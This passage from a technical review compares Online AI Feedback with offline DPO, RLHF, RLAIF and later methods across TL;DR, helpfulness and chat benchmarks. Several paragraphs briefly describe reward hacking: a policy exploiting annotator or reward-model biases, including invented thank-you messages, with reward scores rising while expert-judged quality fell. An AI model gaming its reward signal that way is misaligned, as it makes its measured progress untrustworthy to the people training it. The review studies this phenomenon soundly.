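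The proof covers only a simple class of policies and assumes that the annotator prefers each answer with its true Bradley–Terry probability. If the annotator's preferences differ from people's, the policy learns the annotator's. For OAIF, the theory therefore describes how a policy can quickly learn PaLM 2-L's preferences. This is consistent with the annotator-size results on TL;DR, where fresh answers did not make up for a weak annotator.

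The theory fits the shuffling experiment less well. It assumes that the policy fits each batch as closely as it can before moving on, so the order of the pairs within a batch makes no difference. A policy trained on all the shuffled pairs should therefore do about as well as the online one, but Tang and colleagues found this only in their exceptions. Coverage may explain more of the advantage for larger policies, while smaller ones also seem to need the pairs in the right order.

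Kim and colleagues also ran an experiment close to the missing control. They followed the original TL;DR set-up but used publicly available Pythia models, and the same reward model labelled the answers for both methods. Online DPO trained for five rounds, with new answers generated for each round, while offline DPO made five passes over the answers from the first round. Online DPO kept improving, but offline DPO levelled off early and then got worse, much as it had in the original experiment.

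Different labels cannot explain this result. However, the online policy also trained on about five times as many distinct pairs. A fairer test would train the offline policy on five sets of answers from the SFT baseline.

The advantage was smaller on general chat. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, online DPO reached a length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate of 45.44% after three rounds, compared with 41.26% for offline DPO and 31.97% for the starting model. After one round, online DPO was at 39.83%, below offline DPO.

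### Contrary evidence

Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (*CROCO*, May 2026) found no benefit from online training when they trained EuroLLM-9B, a multilingual model, with DPO on its own answers. In the offline version, the model wrote 64 answers to each prompt and a reward model scored them. Each pair combined the highest-scoring answer with one about two standard deviations below the average. Offline training raised the average score on a set of Danish language tests by about 0.6 points, while online DPO with the same reward model stayed within 0.2 points of the starting model.

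Zhang, Basirat and Elliott think that online training creates a feedback loop in which the policy learns to exploit the reward model's biases. OAIF's annotator can be exploited in the same way, as the invented thank-you messages showed. But Zhang et al. did not measure whether the reward rose while quality fell, so this explanation is untested. Their online version also chose from only 16 answers per prompt instead of 64, which would usually make the pairs less distinct.

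The tests may also be insensitive, since they mostly measure skills such as reading comprehension and general knowledge, on which preference training had little effect. By our arithmetic, multilingual DPO raised scores by an average of only about 0.4 points over seven languages with the model's own answers, and 0.2 with another model's. The comparison covers one model and one language, and Zhang, Basirat and Elliott call it "suggestive".

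Zhang, Zhou and Cai raise a different challenge in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (September 2026). They argue that much of iterative DPO's advantage comes from its explicit preference model, a separate model that learns to predict which answer people prefer. Offline DPO has no such model.

One experiment compared an explicit preference model with a DPO policy, using Pythia models trained on dialogue data labelled by a golden reward model. Both started from the same SFT checkpoint, so the preference model had no size advantage. It estimated the true preference probabilities more closely than the DPO policy did and ranked newly generated answers more accurately.

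Zhang, Zhou and Cai then designed DP3O, an offline method that trains an explicit preference model and then trains the policy to match its probabilities. DP3O generates no new answers, yet it performed about as well as iterative DPO and took about 42% less training time. They accept that on-policy data is "likely part of the story".

If they are right, relabelling the existing pairs with PaLM 2-L should recover some of OAIF's original advantage offline, especially if the policy also learns from PaLM 2-L's confidence, which OAIF discards. But a better preference model cannot explain the results of Lanchantin and colleagues or Kim and colleagues, whose offline and online policies learned from the same labeller. Nor can it explain the shuffling experiment, where even the individual labels were the same. Tang and colleagues had also found that a separate preference model ranks answers more accurately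 than a policy of the same size, but that a policy's ranking accuracy did not predict the quality of its answers.

### When fresh answers are likely to help

These results are compatible if the value of fresh answers depends on how far the policy has moved and how well the labeller judges the new answers. A policy that has barely moved gains little from fresh answers, because the old ones still resemble its own. In the original TL;DR experiment, online DPO overtook offline DPO only after 4,000 steps, and Kim and colleagues found that online DPO pulled ahead on general chat only in the second round. *CROCO*'s offline training made a single pass over 20,000 prompts using the model's own answers, and its gains peaked by step 200, so fresh answers may have had little drift to correct.

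As the policy moves further from its starting point, fresh answers become more useful but also harder to label reliably. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, the small preference model became less accurate as the online policy moved away from the preference model's training data. A program that checks mathematics doesn't have this problem, and a large general-purpose annotator may be less affected than a small reward model.

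Fresh answers probably contributed to OAIF's original win over offline DPO, since the advantage appears in most studies that hold the labels constant. But the annotator-size results suggest that PaLM 2-L's labels also contributed a lot, and on TL;DR perhaps more than the fresh answers did.

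## How does OAIF compare with RLHF and other uses of AI feedback?

RLHF and RLAIF already train on fresh answers from the model being trained, so this cannot explain any advantage OAIF has over them. OAIF differs from them in its algorithm and the source of its labels. In the original experiments, OAIF easily beat both methods on summarization, and much of its lead seems to come from getting labels directly from a large language model instead of through a reward model. In later work, reinforcement learning with a live annotator did about as well as online DPO.

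### The four-way comparison

Guo and colleagues compared four policies on TL;DR: the online and offline DPO policies described earlier, one trained by RLAIF and one trained by RLHF. The RLAIF reward model was trained on PaLM 2-L's preferences, and the RLHF reward model on the dataset's human labels. Human raters preferred online DPO's summary 58% of the time, offline DPO's 7%, RLHF's 6% and RLAIF's 3%. The other 26% were ties.

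A vote for the best of four summaries identifies a clear winner but shows little about the order of the rest, because a policy that always came second would get no votes. The raters' quality scores give a little more information about that order. RLHF averaged 3.38 out of 5, close to offline DPO's 3.46 and well below online DPO's 3.95.

Gemini Pro also compared online DPO with the two reinforcement learning methods one at a time, for each size of annotator:

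| Annotator | Online DPO's win rate against RLHF | Online DPO's win rate against RLAIF |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-XS | 50.44% | 41.30% |
| PaLM 2-S | 63.89% | 52.45% |
| PaLM 2-L | 87.46% | 82.38% |

When the annotator was the same size as the policy, online DPO tied with RLHF and lost to RLAIF. RLAIF's reward model was trained on judgements from PaLM 2-L, so learning from a large model's judgements through a reward model worked better here than learning directly from a small model's.

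### Algorithm or labels?

OAIF uses DPO instead of RLAIF's reinforcement learning, and it takes its labels directly from the annotator. To separate the effects of these two changes, Guo and colleagues trained another policy with online DPO but used RLAIF's reward model to choose between the newly generated answers.

This policy beat RLAIF, so online DPO made better use of the same reward model. But when Gemini Pro compared it with the policy trained on PaLM 2-L's live choices, it won fewer than 30% of comparisons. The source of the labels mattered a great deal, even with the same algorithm and equally fresh answers. Guo and colleagues give no figure for the win over RLAIF, so we can't tell whether the algorithm or the source of the labels mattered more.

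"Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback" attributes the reward model's weakness to staleness, because the model learned from old answers and then had to judge new ones. The experiment can't establish this, since a reward model may also copy PaLM 2-L imperfectly on familiar answers. It would help to measure how often the two disagreed at the start and end of training, as a rise would suggest staleness and a steady rate would suggest poor copying. Tang and colleagues did find that a small preference model became less accurate as the policy changed, so staleness probably played some part.

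Many later studies of online DPO use a reward model as the labeller. In this experiment, the reward model did much worse than the live annotator, so those studies' findings may not fully apply to OAIF.

### Longer answers

OAIF's longer answers may also have helped it against RLHF and RLAIF. But among TL;DR answers of similar length, online DPO had higher average quality scores than RLHF, RLAIF and offline DPO.

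Length alone is therefore unlikely to explain the win, but it may explain part of it. Summaries of the same length can come from different posts, so the comparison would favour online DPO if its shortest summaries were of simple posts and RLHF's longest were of complicated ones. The 58% figure comes from choices between summaries of unequal length, and Guo and colleagues do not recalculate it for summaries of similar length.

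The annotator's instructions may have encouraged the extra length. They describe a summary as a shorter piece of text, but one criterion, coverage, favours longer summaries, and none of the others penalises length.

### A rerun with open models

In *Direct Advantage Regression*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) repeated the OAIF experiments with publicly available models. The policy was Qwen2-7B and the annotator was the much larger Qwen2-72B-Instruct. They also had the annotator rate each answer from 1 to 10, and trained policies on these scores instead of on its choices between answers.

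The table shows each policy's win rate against its starting model, with the average answer length (in characters) in brackets. GPT-4-Turbo judged answers to 1,000 test prompts per task, and the results are averages over three runs.

| Method | Labels | TL;DR | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | Human choices | 67.17% (160) | 81.34% (275) | 77.91% (115) |
| Online DPO (OAIF) | AI choices | 78.47% (207) | 89.77% (654) | 83.55% (45) |
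| RLOO | AI scores | 80.23% (162) | 88.33% (379) | 84.59% (49) |
| PPO | AI scores | 65.87% (146) | 72.86% (185) | 82.19% (29) |
| Best-of-four SFT | AI scores | 98.07% (409) | 88.26% (502) | 84.37% (51) |
| DAR | AI scores | 98.27% (250) | 92.67% (362) | 85.84% (51) |

Online DPO beat offline DPO on all three tasks, as it had in the original experiments. The length problem also returned on Helpfulness, where online DPO's answers were more than twice as long as offline DPO's. He and colleagues report no length-matched comparison. On Harmlessness, online DPO's answers were less than half as long and still won more often, so OAIF does not always lengthen answers. As in the original work, offline DPO learned from human labels, so the rerun doesn't show how much of online DPO's advantage came from fresh answers and how much from better labels.

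RLOO is a simple form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to a prompt and compares each answer's score with the average score of the others. When both methods had a live annotator, RLOO's win rates were within two points of online DPO's on every task, and its answers on Helpfulness were much shorter.

PPO did far worse, but the comparison is weak evidence about PPO in general. He and colleagues found PPO very sensitive to its settings and point readers to more successful implementations. Their PPO policy also learned from the annotator's live scores rather than from a reward model trained beforehand, so the comparison did not test ordinary RLHF.

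### How Direct Advantage Regression works

Direct Advantage Regression (DAR) is He and colleagues' own method. It samples four answers to each prompt, has the annotator score them, and then fine-tunes the policy on all four with different weights. Before a cap, the weight of an answer is

$$w(y) = \exp\left(\frac{A - \alpha d}{\alpha+\beta}\right), \qquad d = \log \pi_t(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

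Here $\pi_t$ is the policy that generated the answers, and $d$ compares how likely the answer is under that policy and under the SFT baseline. $A$ is the answer's score minus the average for its prompt, rescaled by the typical spread of scores in the batch. $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the penalties for moving away from the SFT baseline and from the current policy, respectively. Subtracting $\alpha d$ gives less weight to answers that are already much more likely under the policy than under the baseline.

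He and colleagues argue that DAR benefits from finer-grained feedback than OAIF's binary choices, but their settings discard much of that detail. They set $\alpha+\beta$ to 0.05 and capped the weight at 20. Ignoring $d$, we calculate that an answer 0.15 standard deviations above average reaches the cap, while one equally far below gets a weight of 0.05. DAR therefore comes close to imitating the above-average answers and ignoring the rest.

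Best-of-four SFT, which fine-tunes the policy only on the highest-scoring of four answers, did almost as well as DAR on TL;DR. But its summaries were by far the longest, so part of its 98% win rate may be due to length.

He and colleagues also report that methods using scores needed a third to a fifth as many annotations as those using choices. However, they trained RLOO and DAR with twice the learning rate they used for online DPO, which could explain some of the faster progress.

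In a separate experiment, they replaced the annotator with a reward model trained on human preferences and started from a stronger policy, Qwen2-7B-Instruct. DAR's large advantage on TL;DR did not carry over to MT-Bench, a conversation test scored out of ten. DAR scored 8.53 and RLOO 8.50, each with an uncertainty of about 0.07.

### Are scores more accurate than choices?

He et al. tested ten language models as annotators on pairs of answers that people had already labelled. In all 28 combinations of model and task they report, the model's preferences matched the human labels more often when it scored each answer separately than when it chose between the two. Qwen2-72B-Instruct matched 74.97% of the labels on TL;DR by scoring and 71.35% by choosing. On Harmlessness, GPT-4 matched 79.08% by scoring but only 55.64% by choosing.

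The comparison probably understates the accuracy of OAIF's labels, because He and colleagues averaged the models' accuracy across the two answer orders, whereas OAIF averages the annotator's probabilities across both orders before it picks a winner. The models favoured whichever answer came second, sometimes strongly. Qwen2-72B-Instruct picked the better summary 84.96% of the time when that summary came second and 58.42% when it came first.

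Suppose an annotator sees the same two answers in both orders, and gives the second answer a probability of 0.90 when it is better and 0.60 when it is worse. It picks the second answer both times, so He and colleagues' method counts one right choice and one wrong one. OAIF's method averages the better answer's probability over the two orders, which gives $(0.90 + 0.40)/2 = 0.65$, and so labels the pair correctly. Scoring answers may still be more accurate than choosing between them, but a fair test would let the choosing method correct for position in this way.

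### Who judges, when and in what form

In their 2026 survey, Zhao and colleagues group OAIF with RLHF and reinforcement learning on mathematics problems because all three train on the policy's own answers. They treat the kind of feedback as secondary, but the reward-model experiment suggests that the source of the feedback can matter a great deal within this group. Methods that use AI feedback differ in which model gives it, when, and in what form.

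Constitutional AI and RLAIF collect the AI judgements before reinforcement learning begins, while direct RLAIF and DAR collect them during training. In the self-rewarding approach of Yuan and colleagues (2024), the policy scores its own answers, and the best and worst form a pair for DPO. This needs no second model, but Guo and colleagues point out that it ties the annotator to the policy's size and architecture. OAIF can use a larger annotator, which improved its results considerably.

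*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) describes a more recent method that uses written critiques for tasks where good judgements are too expensive to collect for every answer. A strong "expert" model, standing in for a human expert, critiques and scores a limited number of answers. A weaker model learns to imitate these judgements and acts as the reward model. At intervals, the expert judges new answers from the current policy, and the reward model trains on those judgements too.

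| Method | Judge | When it judges | Form of the judgement | Separate reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI | Language model following written principles | Before reinforcement learning | Choice between two answers | Yes, also trained on human labels |
| RLAIF | Language model | Before reinforcement learning | Choice between two answers | Yes |
| Direct RLAIF, DAR | Language model | During training | Score for each answer | No |
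| Self-rewarding | The policy itself | During training | Score for each answer | No |
| OAIF | Any language model | Every training step | Choice between two answers | No |
| Ye and Benton | Stronger language model | At intervals during training | Critique and score | Yes, updated at intervals |

Ye and Benton trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories, with Claude Opus 4.1 as the expert. They measured how much the policy improved when the expert scored every answer. With the updated reward model, they matched that improvement using a third as many expert judgements, and got about 80% of it using a twentieth as many. When Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for AI alignment experiments and Claude Opus 4.5 judged them, they got the full improvement with a tenth as many judgements.

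The critiques seem to have made the reward model harder to exploit. A version trained on the same number of scores but no critiques failed within 200 steps of every update, as its scores kept rising while the expert's fell. Training on critiques alone worked about as well as training on both.

These results weaken Guo and colleagues' case against retraining a reward model. Retraining can save many calls to an expensive judge, although it complicates the process. The evidence is limited to two tasks with one or two runs per method, and the same expert supplied the feedback and evaluated the results.

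### Annotators weaker than the policy

Judging two answers is often easier than writing a good one, so a weak model might improve a stronger one. In Guo and colleagues' Helpfulness experiment, a PaLM 2-S policy trained with the weaker PaLM 2-XS as annotator beat its SFT baseline in 77.36% of comparisons. With the stronger PaLM 2-L as annotator, it won 92.19%.

In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) found that a weak annotator can work well offline and fail online. They fine-tuned models of at most 0.5 billion parameters on part of a human preference dataset and used them to label the remaining pairs. They then trained a larger policy offline, giving more weight to labels the annotator was more confident about. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, this method beat training with the full set of human labels on all four datasets.

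They also trained a 3-billion-parameter policy online with a 0.5-billion-parameter annotator. The table shows how often an independent reward model preferred the trained policy's answers to those of its SFT baseline. HH-RLHF combines the Helpfulness and Harmlessness data.

| Labeller and training | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Weak annotator, offline | 61.3% | 56.6% |
| Weak annotator, online | 55.1% | 46.2% |
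| Separate reward model, online | 85.3% | 66.9% |

On TL;DR, online training with the weak annotator left the policy worse than its starting point. Afzali and colleagues attribute this to the shift from the dataset's answers to the policy's own. The separate reward model also had about 0.5 billion parameters, so small size alone was not the problem. The size of the loss is uncertain, because their main results report both 73.3% and 62.7% for what appears to be the same offline method with the same policy.

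This finding is compatible with the PaLM 2-XS result because Afzali and colleagues' annotator was in effect a small reward model trained on old pairs, while PaLM 2-XS was a general-purpose model following written instructions. The finding supports Guo and colleagues' worry about stale reward models, though the success of the separate reward model shows that a fixed one can still work well online.

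### Would imitation work as well?

A developer with access to a stronger model could have it write answers for the policy to imitate, instead of having it judge the policy's answers. Sharma and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* that this simpler approach often works better. Developers had commonly used a weaker model such as GPT-3.5 to write the examples for supervised fine-tuning and a stronger one such as GPT-4 to give feedback. Sharma and colleagues attribute virtually all of the improvement from the feedback stage to this mismatch. Supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers outperformed the existing two-stage methods.

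The objection applies to OAIF's main results, because PaLM 2-L was much stronger than the policy and Guo and colleagues did not train a policy on answers written by PaLM 2-L. Such training might have achieved a similar gain over the SFT baseline with less compute.

The objection that imitating the annotator's answers might work better is weaker when the annotator is a smaller model. PaLM 2-S improved with feedback from PaLM 2-XS, and it would be less likely to improve by copying that model's answers. The objection also doesn't affect the comparison with RLAIF, since both methods used feedback from PaLM 2-L. OAIF could still make better use of that feedback than RLAIF, even if imitation were better than both.

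### Present use

OAIF's training loop is available in TRL, an open-source library for training language models. Hugging Face credits the method to Guo and colleagues in its documentation for the *Online DPO Trainer*, but the software is more general than OAIF because a developer can supply either a judge that compares two answers or a reward model that scores each one. The documentation's example uses PairRM, a model built to rank pairs of answers, instead of a general-purpose language model with written instructions.

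Hugging Face tested the trainer on TL;DR, using reward models as labellers and GPT-4 to compare the summaries with ones written by people. The win rate was 54.2% for online DPO and 42.2% for offline DPO with a policy of 1 billion parameters, 74.6% and 51.7% with 2.8 billion, and 79.6% and 70.1% with 6.9 billion. These runs support online DPO, but they did not include a live language-model annotator.

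Hugging Face's TRL library now labels its online DPO trainer experimental. In September 2026, the library's *Examples* page listed one project that used online DPO and 19 that used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples a group of answers to each prompt, scores them, and makes the above-average ones more likely. The maintainers choose which projects to list, so these counts don't measure how many people use each method. Many of the GRPO examples involve games, mathematics or software tools, where a program can often check the result without an AI judge.

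GRPO can also learn from a language model's judgements, and Lanchantin and colleagues found that it performed about as well as online DPO. The choice may depend mostly on the feedback available, since GRPO needs a score for each answer and DPO needs only to know which of two answers is preferred. Ye and Benton used GRPO throughout. When Claude Opus scored every answer, the average score rose by 39 points out of 100 for stories and 18 for experiment plans, after roughly 100,000 judgements. They stopped there because further training made the policy's answers increasingly alike.
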